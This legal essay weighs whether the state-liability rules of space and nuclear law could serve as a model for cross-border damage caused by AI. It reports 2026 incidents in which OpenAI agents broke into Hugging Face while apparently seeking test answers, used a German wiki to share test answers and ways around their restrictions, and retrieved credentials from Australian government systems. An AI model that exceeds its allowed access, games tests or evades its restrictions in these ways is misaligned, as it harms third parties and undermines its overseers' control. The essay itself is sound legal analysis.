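# State liability in space and nuclear law as a model for damage caused by AI

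## Two ways a state can owe compensation for cross-border damage

When an activity in one country causes damage in another, the victims usually have to sue the person or company that caused it, in whichever national court will hear them. Space flight and nuclear power are exceptions, covered by treaties that governments wrote in the 1960s and 1970s, when a single accident seemed able to do more harm abroad than a private party could pay for. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state pays for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if no one was at fault. The Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions place a similar duty on the company that runs the plant, backed by its state.

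Artificial intelligence has no such treaty. Whether it should have one became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents (programs that work through a task without a person guiding each step) got into strangers' computers, some in other countries. Few writers have proposed a full state-liability treaty for AI, and many of the relevant arguments come from people who were thinking about satellites or reactors.

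### Responsibility and liability

International lawyers distinguish state responsibility from state liability. State responsibility is what a state owes when it breaks an international obligation. State liability is a state's duty to compensate for damage even if it broke no rule.

A state can owe compensation under responsibility, because it broke a rule, or under liability, because a separate rule makes it pay for damage caused by lawful activity. A man who climbs the fence and takes his neighbour's apples owes her for them because he broke a rule. If he digs a cellar on his own land, with every permit in order, and her wall cracks, he owes her for the wall only if a separate rule makes him pay for damage his digging causes. Between states, responsibility covers police officers who cross a border to arrest someone without permission, and liability covers a lawfully launched satellite that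 comes down on a foreign barn.

State responsibility, the duty to compensate for damage caused by breaking international law, is the general rule and applies to every state. Liability for damage caused by lawful activity exists, for the most part, only where states have agreed to it by treaty. A victim who cannot show that a state broke international law therefore usually needs a treaty, and most technologies are not covered by one.

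How much the victim has to prove is a separate matter. Fault liability requires proof of carelessness or intent. Strict liability does not, but it usually leaves the defendant some defences. Absolute liability is strict liability with almost no defences, and the 1972 Convention uses the term for damage on the ground. If a dog gets out of a garden and bites a postman, under a fault rule the owner pays only if the postman can show that she was careless, for instance by leaving the gate open. Under a strict rule she pays even if she had latched the gate, unless she has a recognised excuse, such as a burglar having unlatched it. Under an absolute rule she pays even if a burglar unlatched it.

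Any of these standards can apply to a company as well as a state, and most of the public argument about AI accidents so far has concerned companies. In *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, University of Utah law professor Matthew Tokson describes two camps in the United States. One would make AI companies strictly liable when an agent breaks out and causes damage. The other would ask whether the company was negligent or the accident was unforeseeable. As he describes them, neither camp asks the government to pay.

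### Whose acts count as the state's own

The standard statement of the law of state responsibility is a set of articles adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. A commentary on the legal-news site Mondaq outlines them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Articles 4 to 11 contain the rules of attribution, which determine when conduct counts as the state's own. They cover state organs, bodies that exercise governmental authority and, in certain circumstances, private actors who act on the state's behalf.

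A private company's acts are normally not the state's own, even if the company has its headquarters there, pays taxes there or holds a government licence. The claimant has to show that the state directed or controlled the conduct, which is hard to prove to the standard courts require. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice accepted that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because it had no proof that the United States effectively controlled the operations in which they occurred. Hosting a software company involves a state far less than paying and arming rebels, so it is not enough either. Mondaq's commentary on AI similarly concludes that a state may avoid responsibility even where it financed a harmful operation or benefited from it.

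When the state itself runs the system, attribution is easy, because under Article 4 the acts of an army or a ministry belong to the state, whatever software it uses. The claimant must still find an obligation that the state has broken, since the 2001 articles set out the consequences of breaking rules, while the rules themselves come from treaties and custom. *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post by Tsvetelina van Benthem on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, examines one candidate, the obligation to respect another state's sovereignty. A state can breach it by infringing another state's territorial integrity or by interfering with its inherently governmental functions. Van Benthem imagines a state whose defensive AI mounts an operation abroad without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Whether that is a breach depends partly on whether the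 obligation requires intent, and she notes a lingering debate over whether custom recognises the obligation at all.

A claim against a state is harder to make when a private company causes the accident. Suppose an American firm's AI agent damages the computers of an Australian ministry, and no American official ordered it or knew of it. Australia cannot treat the agent's acts as those of the United States, so it cannot meet the first condition for holding the United States responsible for the intrusion itself. Nor can it claim compensation without showing that the United States broke a rule, because no treaty creates that kind of liability for AI. Australia could still argue that the United States breached its own duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. It would have to establish what those steps were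 and that the United States had not taken them. Otherwise, Australia could only pursue the company under Australian law.

### The incidents of 2026

Here, an uncontrolled AI system is one that acts outside the limits its developer or user set and that they cannot promptly stop. A company that could switch its agents off in a minute, but learns what they did only weeks later, has not stopped them promptly.

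Control also depends on who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who has them can run a copy. Nothing in the published accounts of the 2026 incidents suggests that weights left the developer. These are the easy cases because one known company, OpenAI, ran the agents and could shut them down once it knew.

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had switched off some of their safety filters for the test. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the intruder took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys for internal systems, and spread through several of them over a weekend. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets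 and some service credentials, and was still assessing whether any partner or customer data was affected. Five days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own. It said it had learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's announcement, and it judged that the models had gone looking for the solutions to their test.

Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on 31 July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not take legal action for now, according to The Straits Times. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both based in the United States. The break-in was the most serious of the three as an intrusion, but it gave no foreign government an obvious claim.

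DSEwiki is a German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits there between May and June 2026, and that nobody noticed until late August. *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), which carries AFP's account, puts the number of messages at about 18,000. The agents used the site to swap answers to test questions and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI said it could not respond immediately because the researchers had declined to show it their findings before publication. But it had known of the incident for weeks, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

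These reports describe a site overrun with other people's messages. They give no figure for the loss and mention no apology or payment to the site's operator. The harm crossed a border, but it fell on a private website and probably cost its operator little beyond the clean-up. Governments rarely take up claims that small on a citizen's behalf.

The Australian case comes closest to a dispute between a state and a foreign company. An experimental OpenAI model, not meant for release and without the usual safeguards, had the task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, Services Australia's portal for data on the national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*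 (2026) calls this the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The model ran commands on the server, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to the OpenAI statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length. The same statement covers three other bodies:

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public mapping tool returned configuration data and logs to the model.
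- At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and the material that the agents downloaded appears to have been public already.

OpenAI did not find that any individual's medical or crime records had been accessed. Australian officials said the portal is separate from the systems that hold personal Medicare information (News, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). The information taken from the portal has since become public (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

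Much of this information comes from OpenAI, whose model did the damage, and OpenAI has changed its account at least once. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of correspondence tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia through an inbox for public tip-offs and said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its later statement lists credentials among the things retrieved. Australia has conducted its own forensic investigation, with help from its signals-intelligence agency, and a rapid government review. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) notes that the government had not yet published the review when it announced its response in November.

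OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says "We are sorry" and concedes that the company should have handled its response better. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated that concession to Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The company promised technical support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defences and a local task force, but this help is voluntary and OpenAI decides how much to give. OpenAI also disclosed that reviewing what its agents did costs it more than US$500,000 a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026), but none of that money goes to victims. The press accounts mention no compensation in any of the three incidents.

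Australian law produced no remedy either. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Qubit, citing the *Guardian*, says OpenAI can expect no further legal consequences. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor in privacy terms but unacceptable, and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. His government plans a safety regulator with power to fine AI companies, compulsory reporting of incidents and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that until the law changes, companies decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about incidents. The planned measures would regulate and punish companies, but fines are not compensation, and the measures would not give Australia a claim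 against the United States.

### Who should pay

The sums in the Medicare case are probably small, covering staff time, a forensic investigation and rebuilding some security. The legal position would be the same if an agent had shut down hospitals, and people who disagree about who should pay have that sort of accident in mind.

Under the space model, the United States would owe Australia compensation because OpenAI operated from its territory or under its authority, and nobody would need to show that an American official or anyone at OpenAI had done anything wrong. Under a model roughly like nuclear law, OpenAI would owe the compensation, again without proof of fault, and the United States would cover some of what the company could not pay. A third position is that only whoever was careless should pay. This needs no new treaty, since courts already know how to judge carelessness, and a developer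 who took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing.

How well the last position works depends on whether victims can prove carelessness. In the Hugging Face case, the developers could say that they had not anticipated what happened. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects that defence to weaken. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that showing a company could have foreseen such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". But a foreign victim also has to show what the company did and failed to do, and most of that evidence is in the company's own logs. Services Australia, for example, first heard of its intruder from OpenAI, almost three months after the event.

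## How the 1972 Space Liability Convention works

The United States answers for the acts of American rocket companies as if they were its own, but it does not do so for OpenAI's agents. The difference comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding agreement of space law, in which governments accepted two duties that they do not have for ordinary businesses. Article VI covers state responsibility and Article VII covers state liability. The 1972 Convention fills in the details of Article VII.

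### Answering for private companies

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state, usually the one where the company is based or operates.

Lawyers disagree about how much this adds to the ordinary rules of attribution. According to Pedrazzi's encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (2008), most of them think the article attributes all private space activity to the company's home state. On the majority reading, if an American company tested a weapon on the Moon, which the 1967 treaty forbids, the United States would have broken the treaty even if no official knew of the test. On the narrower reading, the state only has to authorise and supervise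 the company, and it is not responsible if it can show that it did both properly and that the company acted beyond its control. Pedrazzi attributes the narrower reading to "at least one scholar" and cites his own work for it.

*129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson, traces the majority reading to a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private companies from space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. Companies could go, but their governments would answer for them. The text came almost word for word from a Soviet draft, and the American delegate asked only for a small change of wording.

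Nelson discusses two writers who challenge this reading. Curtis Schmeichel argued in 2010 that "national activities" means the activities of the nation, so a company's acts count only if the general rules already attribute them to the state. Steven Bartz adds that the word "national" appears in the article's first sentence but not in the sentence on supervising private bodies, which suggests that the drafters meant two different things. If they are right, private missions may not have to comply with the 1967 treaty at all. Companies now account for about 70% of launches.

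Nelson thinks the two readings lead to much the same result in practice, because a state cannot lawfully authorise what the treaty forbids it to do, and a state that misses a breach will probably be accused of poor supervision. That seems right for a government that was careless or complicit. It is less convincing where the government supervised well and the company deceived it, because the majority reading still makes the state responsible and the narrower one does not.

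Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty applies when someone breaks the treaty, while Article VII covers accidents. Article VII makes a state "internationally liable" for damage to another state or its people caused by an object that it launched, whose launch it procured, or that was launched from its territory or facility. It does not require fault or wrongdoing, but it leaves open whether the state has any defence, how to value the damage and where to bring a claim.

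Negotiations to settle these points took so long that the UN General Assembly recorded its "deepest dissatisfaction" with the delay. The negotiations produced the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), which entered into force in September of that year. The law firm Ashurst counts 100 ratifications, and Pedrazzi noted in 2008 that every space power was bound by the convention.

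### What counts as damage, and who launched

The Convention covers death, injury, "other impairment of health", and loss of or damage to property, whoever owns it. A "space object" includes its component parts and the rocket that carried it, so a fuel tank or a loose bolt qualifies, and most lawyers think dead satellites and their fragments do too. Launching includes attempted launching, so the treaty covers damage from a rocket that explodes a minute after take-off, before reaching space, and drops debris on a neighbouring country.

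The Convention less clearly covers harm without a collision or contamination. Pedrazzi considers it an open question whether damage caused by a satellite's radio signals, for example, is covered. He is sure only that the causal link must be fairly direct, and he thinks the Convention cannot solve the liability problems of satellite navigation. If a navigation satellite broadcasts a wrong position and a ship runs aground, the shipowner's government would have a hard time claiming for the loss under a treaty written for falling hardware.

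A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. A single launch can have several launching states. If Kenya pays India to launch a Kenyan satellite from a third country, all three are launching states. A state acquires this status at launch and, under the treaty's wording, keeps it even if it later sells the satellite or a hacker takes control of it.

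The Convention contains no express rule for private launches, which barely existed in 1972. This causes little trouble in practice, because a state is liable for launches from its territory, including those by private companies. A private launch from a platform on the high seas is a harder case. Some writers think the Convention does not cover it, but most use Article VI of the 1967 treaty to treat the company's launch as a launch by its home state.

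### Absolute liability on the ground, fault in orbit

Article II makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. The claimant only has to prove the damage, show that the space object caused it and identify a launching state.

The drafters had practical reasons for not requiring a country hit by debris to prove fault. Von der Dunk points out in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025) that such a country may lack the technology to work out what went wrong on board. Space flight also looked unusually dangerous, even for the most advanced states. The people underneath had no part in the activity and could do nothing to protect themselves.

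Article III sets a different rule for damage anywhere else, when one state's space object hits another's or harms the people on board. The launching state pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. Von der Dunk attributes the difference to the equality of the parties, since two satellite operators have chosen the same risk and have broadly similar technology, unlike a farmer and a space agency. The Convention does not define fault.

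The two rules can apply to a single accident. Suppose a Russian and an American satellite collide and the wreckage kills someone in Mongolia. Under Article IV, both states are absolutely liable to Mongolia. They are also jointly and severally liable, which means that Mongolia can collect the whole sum from either. The two states then divide the cost between themselves according to fault, or equally if their shares of the fault can't be established. Under Article V, states that launch together are also jointly and severally liable. They may agree on shares in advance, but the victim's government can still claim the whole sum from any one of them.

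A launching state can escape absolute liability only to the extent that the claimant state, or the people it represents, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. Storms, sabotage by a third party and bad luck are not excuses. The launching state has no defence at all if its own activity broke international law.

Article VII of the Convention excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals, and to foreigners who are taking part in the operation or who have accepted an invitation to be near the launch or recovery area. An American whose barn is hit by an American rocket must therefore rely on American law, although the Convention would cover a Mexican whose barn was hit across the border. The Convention was meant to settle claims between states, and it left each state to decide how to protect its own citizens.

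### Bringing a claim

Under the Convention, the victim's government makes the claim through diplomatic channels. The state of the victim's nationality has priority. If it does not claim, the state where the damage happened may do so, and after that the state where the victim lives permanently. The Convention says only that these states "may" claim, so a victim cannot use it to compel a government that prefers not to quarrel with a space power. The victim can still sue in the launching state's courts, but a state cannot bring a treaty claim for the same damage while that case is running. The victim does not have to try those courts before a state brings a claim, although international law normally requires this.

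A state must present its claim within one year of the damage or of identifying the liable state. A state that did not know the facts has a year from when it learned of them or could reasonably have been expected to. These deadlines apply even if the full extent of the damage is unclear, but the state can revise its claim until a year after the full extent is known.

Compensation must put the victim in the position they would have been in without the damage. The Convention sets no maximum amount.

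If diplomacy has not settled the matter within a year of the claimant submitting its documents, either side can demand a Claims Commission of three members. Each side appoints one member, and they choose the chair together. The launching state cannot block the Commission by refusing to take part, because the UN Secretary-General can appoint the chair on request and the chair can then sit alone. The Commission has a year to publish a reasoned award, so the process should take about two and a half years from claim to award.

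A Claims Commission's award binds the parties only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must "consider in good faith". Pedrazzi regards this as the Convention's main flaw, because it gives a victim state generous rules but no court that can enforce them. A published award against a government would still embarrass it, though nobody knows by how much, because no state has ever asked for a Commission.

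### Cosmos 954

Canada made the only claim under the Convention. On 18 September 1977 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a military satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor. It soon behaved abnormally, and on 24 January 1978 it broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

According to Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was coming down. Later on the day it came down, the Soviet ambassador said his government had thought any surviving pieces might land near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. He said the reactor was designed to burn up completely and that he expected no sizeable hazard. Canada urgently asked for details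 of the reactor and received some in March and more at the end of May.

Meanwhile, Canadian soldiers and nuclear officials searched the area from the air and on the ground until October, with a break for the spring thaw. All but two of the fragments they found were radioactive, and a few were radioactive enough to kill. The United States sent people and equipment and did not ask to be repaid. The Soviet Union also offered specialists, but Canada turned them down.

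Canada's claim was difficult because nobody had been hurt and no building had been hit. The debris fell on land where almost nobody lived, so Canada had to explain what the damage was. It mainly argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this counted as damage to property. On this view, Article XII, on full compensation, required the Soviet Union to pay for the search and clean-up as the cost of restoring the land. Canada also relied on Article VII of the 1967 treaty and on general international law. It argued that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle that binds states even without a treaty, and that the satellite had violated its sovereignty merely by entering its airspace.

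In *After the Fall*, a detailed analysis, the Canadian lawyers Schwartz and Berlin (1982) find the sovereignty argument weak. The treaty's definition of damage leaves out affronts to a state's dignity, and the Soviet delegate said expressly during the negotiations that it should exclude them. Schwartz and Berlin also think Moscow could have argued, correctly, that the Convention was meant to be complete and that Canada could not rely on vaguer law to claim more.

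Schwartz and Berlin defend Canada's claim for clean-up costs with a hypothetical. An army brigade practising with landmines crosses into a neighbouring country by mistake, and afterwards cannot remember where it laid mines or how many. The neighbour sweeps the whole area and finds only a few. Schwartz and Berlin say it should recover the cost of the entire sweep, because nobody could safely use any of the land until someone had checked it. On that view, the damage in Canada covered the whole area that people had reason to fear, and the search was part of the repair. The argument is good, but no tribunal has ruled on it.

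Canada's arithmetic was restrained:

| Phase of the operation in 1978 | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| 21 April to 15 October | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
| Both | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |

In its claim over Cosmos 954, Canada asked only for its extra costs, not for staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It also left out interest and the American contribution, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about three million dollars.

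Canada filed its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the Convention's one-year deadline. The Soviet Union replied in May, citing the space treaties' rules on returning astronauts and lost objects and referring to an unintentional emergency landing. Talks began in February 1980, shortly after Canada became entitled to request a Claims Commission. The Soviet Union may have started talking then to avoid a public award, though the timing could be a coincidence.

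After three rounds of talks, Canada and the Soviet Union reached a tentative agreement in November 1980 and signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, a little over a fifth of what the operation had cost Canada. Cohen (1981), in *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash*, a news report from the day of the signing, gave the sum as $2.55 million, evidently in US dollars, and noted that it was less than half the claim.

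The protocol's three short articles do not mention the Convention, liability or damage. They describe the payment as "full and final settlement" of everything connected with the satellite's disintegration. Canada gave up the right it had reserved to claim for damage it might discover later. The Soviet Union never accepted that the Convention obliged it to pay.

So the case did not settle whether the Convention covers clean-up costs. The UN General Assembly addressed that question in 1992 in a set of principles on nuclear power sources in space. Under Principle 9, compensation includes properly documented expenses for search, recovery and clean-up. The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi gives them great weight in interpreting the Convention.

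The Cosmos 954 case was a modest success for the treaty. The Soviet Union paid Canada during the Cold War, about three years after the accident, and Canada did not have to prove carelessness. Responsibility was also unusually easy to establish, because everyone knew whose satellite it was, Soviet representatives admitted that the debris was theirs, and one fragment had Cyrillic letters on it.

### The 2009 collision

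The collision of two satellites about 800 kilometres above Siberia on 10 February 2009 could have tested the fault rule. Iridium 33 was a working communications satellite owned by an American company, and Cosmos 2251 was a Russian military satellite that had been out of control for more than thirteen years (von der Dunk 2009). In *2009 Iridium-Cosmos Collision*, a Secure World Foundation fact sheet, Weeden (2010) counts 1,875 catalogued fragments larger than ten centimetres, many of which will stay in orbit for decades.

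Russia blamed Iridium for not moving its satellite, since Cosmos 2251 could no longer maneuver. It added, correctly, that international law did not oblige it to remove a dead satellite from orbit. Iridium answered that it had no duty to move its satellite even if it had known a collision was coming. The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* concludes that neither side had enough evidence to prove fault, because the information conflicted and the tracking data for that region were poor.

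Weeden's account suggests that poor tracking was only part of the problem. Both the American and the Russian military had data accurate enough to show a very close approach, but neither included these two satellites in its checks. The American military had once sent Iridium daily warnings, but the warnings were so numerous and imprecise that they stopped before the collision. Space law has no standard of care, so it is hard to say who was careless. Von der Dunk makes the same point about the Convention more generally, noting that no technical standard exists by which an operator could show that it had done enough.

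It was also unclear which states counted as launching states of Iridium 33. A Russian rocket had launched it from Kazakhstan for an American owner, and nobody had registered it with the United Nations. Russia may therefore have been a launching state of both satellites, which would complicate a claim against it under an article that covers damage between objects of different launching states. Neither Russia nor the United States made a claim under the Convention. If a piece of either satellite had hit a house in Mongolia, Mongolia could have claimed compensation without proving fault.

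### Claims since 1981

No state is known to have made another claim. McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* describes Cosmos 954 as the only known case of one state claiming compensation from another for damage caused by a space object. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention*, a glossary page reviewed in September 2026, also lists only one formal use. The page is not a strong source, but it matches the legal literature. Weeden's fact sheet describes the Convention as never formally invoked, but Canada's statement of claim contradicts this.

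States have made few claims under the convention, mostly because falling objects have done little harm to people on the ground. Schwartz and Berlin cite a newspaper count of at least 45 cases before mid-1979 in which pieces of one country's rockets or satellites turned up in another. The only casualty was a cow in Cuba. Before the American space station Skylab came down over Australia in July 1979, NASA's chief lawyer promised that the United States would pay for any damage. Nobody reported any, and Australia made no claim.

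The Convention has not always been available in more recent cases of debris damage. In March 2024 a piece of equipment discarded from the International Space Station went through the roof of a family home in Naples, Florida. The family claimed compensation from NASA under American law, because the Convention gives Americans no claim against the United States. If the debris had hit a house in Cuba, the Convention's rule of absolute liability would have applied.

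### What states did at home

A government that must pay without limit for accidents caused by companies wants to know what those companies are doing and to recover some of its money. Von der Dunk connects these two motives to the spread of national space laws. The state issues a licence with safety conditions, and in return the operator takes out insurance or promises to reimburse the state for what it has to pay abroad. He worries about whether governments can still judge the technology, now that private companies hire so many of the best engineers. The drafters of the 1967 treaty had assumed that the state would always know more than the firms it supervised.

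In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss to third parties that a licensed launch could plausibly cause, and the company must insure against it, up to $500 million. The federal government covers successful claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, which is much more in today's money. Congress has to vote the funds, and it has granted this cover for limited periods and renewed it repeatedly. If an American rocket did $800 million of damage in Mexico City and the licence required the full $500 million of insurance, the insurer would pay that and American taxpayers would pay the other $300 million. The Convention would entitle Mexico to the whole $800 million from the United States, regardless of that split.

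Britain's original rule was harsher, as its Outer Space Act of 1986 made licence-holders repay the government for any claim, without limit. Companies complained that nobody could insure an unlimited risk, and since 2015 licences have capped the amount, normally at €60 million. The UK Space Agency's *Written ministerial statement on laying the departmental minute*, dated 12 November 2026, announces limits that vary with the mission and reward operators who take security and sustainability seriously. Companies that repair satellites in orbit or fly to the Moon will owe nothing to third parties if they launch before the end of 2030. The government estimates that the changes could cost it up to £50 million more on any single claim. It considers a claim unlikely, and notes that nobody has yet made one over a British-licensed space object.

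Estonia's cabinet, by contrast, backed a bill on 26 November that would let the state recover an entire international payment from a satellite operator, even one that was not at fault, Teige (2026) reports in *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance*. Operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident and would have to pay the rest themselves. One large claim is a greater risk to a small country than to Britain, but Estonia may find that few companies want a licence on those terms.

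## The case for making states absolutely liable for AI damage

Britain makes its satellite companies buy insurance partly because Britain would have to pay for the damage if one of their satellites crashed in Portugal. It doesn't have that reason to make its AI companies buy insurance. If a British company's AI agent wrecked the computers of a hospital in Porto, the hospital could try to sue the company, but Britain would owe nothing unless it had broken a rule of international law.

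In its simplest form, a treaty copied from the 1972 Convention would make a state pay for damage abroad caused by an uncontrolled AI system whose developer worked under that state's authority, however careful the developer had been. Nobody seems to have worked out such a treaty in full. The arguments for it come from lawyers writing about weapons, hacking and satellites, most of whom wanted something narrower.

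### Why fault is a poor test

The patients in Porto did not buy the AI system, agree to its terms or earn anything from it. In *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) gives a similar reason for the original rule on falling satellites, explaining that a few governments ran a dangerous activity and kept all its benefits, so it seemed fair that they should also pay for the damage it caused.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Few people outside the space powers gained much from satellites in the 1960s, whereas people everywhere now use AI systems made in a few countries, and some victims will be paying customers. Like the Convention, a treaty could exclude people who took part in the activity. Customers would then rely on their contracts and consumer law, and the treaty would protect third parties. A hospital can also defend itself to some extent by keeping its software up to date, while a farmer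 can do nothing about a falling satellite. But it is a lot to expect a hospital to keep out agents like the ones that got into Hugging Face.

Carelessness is also hard to prove. It normally means failing to guard against something that a sensible person would have foreseen, and developers often cannot foresee what their systems will do. Robin Geiss, then a professor of international law at Glasgow, raised this problem at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2016. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Geiss 2016), he calls it "predictable unpredictability", because everyone knows that such a system will sometimes do something unexpected, but not what or when. He imagines a commander who fields a thoroughly tested weapon with every approval, which then breaks the laws of war in a confused battle. The commander was not careless, the machine has no intentions, and it may be impossible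 to find out what went wrong. Some rules of war can be broken only intentionally or carelessly, so the victims may have no claim under those rules.

A court could get round this by treating the unpredictability itself as a warning. In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof rejects that approach for criminal trials of commanders, because human soldiers are unpredictable too and every commander would be permanently on notice that a crime might happen. Her point creates a problem for civil claims against AI developers. If unpredictability counts as a warning, a developer is careless whenever it lets a system act on its own, which amounts to strict liability. If it does not count, the victim loses whenever the system does something new. Under a rule that ignores fault, courts would not have to decide whether unpredictability counts as a warning.

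In many accidents, fault will be easier to prove. For example, OpenAI had switched off some safety filters before its models broke into Hugging Face, and a claimant could cite that as evidence of fault. In such a case absolute liability helps the victim less, mainly by removing the need to obtain the developer's internal logs.

### Why the home state

Portugal cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in London or make the laboratory test a model before using it. It can ban the company's products, but that might not help, because a model can cause damage without being on sale, as the experimental OpenAI model that got into Australia's Medicare portal was not. Only the developer's home state can license it, look at its test results and order it to stop, but that state currently has little financial reason to do any of this to protect people abroad.

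If the home state had to pay for damage caused by AI, it would have a reason to regulate AI. Li cites the argument, made about space, that it is in a state's own interest to pass effective laws, to avoid unexpected costs. He notes that Luxembourg holds its space companies liable for any damage their activities cause.

National space laws give this argument some support. Their licensing rules are weak evidence, because the 1967 treaty already requires states to authorise and supervise their companies. Their insurance and reimbursement rules are better evidence, because the treaties don't require them and governments added them even though only one state has ever made a claim. Even this evidence is limited, since ministers don't pay for damage personally and a later government may have to cover it.

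A duty of due diligence would also give the home state a reason to supervise, but a weaker one. A state meets that duty by taking reasonable steps, even if an accident follows. Under absolute liability, the state would owe the same compensation for an accident however many inspections it had documented, so it would gain from any precaution that prevented accidents, including those no court had considered. The difference matters most for a new technology. Geiss observes that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable for autonomous systems, and that due-diligence duties "remain empty shells" until someone spells it out.

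### What lawyers have proposed

Crootof and Geiss both wrote about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human directing them. Crootof imagines an armed vessel that patrols a stretch of sea, mistakes a cruise ship for a warship and sinks it. A war crime requires a person who acted intentionally or recklessly, and in this case there may be none. She proposes holding states responsible for "war torts", a new category of serious violations of the laws of war, even if no individual is guilty. She also argues for strict liability.

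A war tort falls under state responsibility because it breaks a rule, and Geiss sees no particular difficulty in attributing to a state what its army's weapons do. Crootof's later article, also titled *War Torts* (2022), looks beyond autonomous weapons to all civilians harmed in war. It starts from the fact that nobody is liable when a lawful attack harms them by accident, a problem closer to state liability.

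Geiss cites the 1972 Convention as a precedent for making states strictly liable for unpredictable, high-risk activities. As an alternative, he suggests reversing the burden of proof, so that the state would have to show it was not at fault. He admits that he does not know how such a rule would work in war, where machines are built to cause damage. That difficulty largely disappears for civilian AI, because coding agents are not built to damage hospitals, and any such damage would plainly be an accident. His suggestion may therefore suit an AI company's agents better than the weapons he was discussing, although a private company's agents would be harder to attribute to the state.

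The proposals on hacking separate payment from wrongdoing more clearly. In 2014 hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and published its private files, to stop the release of a comedy about North Korea's leader. The United States blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions, but it never said that the attack had broken international law. In *International Cybertorts*, Crootof (2018) suggests that governments avoid saying so because it might limit their own hacking. She proposes that states should pay for "international cybertorts", acts that use or damage computers or networks and cause significant harm across a border, whether or not the acts were lawful. The victim state could then ask for money without proving a breach of international law, and would have less reason to retaliate. Crootof leaves open whether the state should pay regardless of fault.

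In *Duties Owed*, Walton reaches a similar result without a new treaty. She argues that customary law already obliges states to prevent and remedy cross-border harm, and that liability follows from the harm itself if it is serious enough and the causal link is close enough. She mentions space objects, misfired weapons and mines as earlier applications of the duty, and extends it to state-sponsored cyber attacks too minor to count as a use of force. If she is right about custom, some victims of cross-border hacking already have a claim. But Walton calls this part of the law controversial, and Canada never got a ruling on a related argument it made over Cosmos 954, so victims would be unwise to depend on such a claim.

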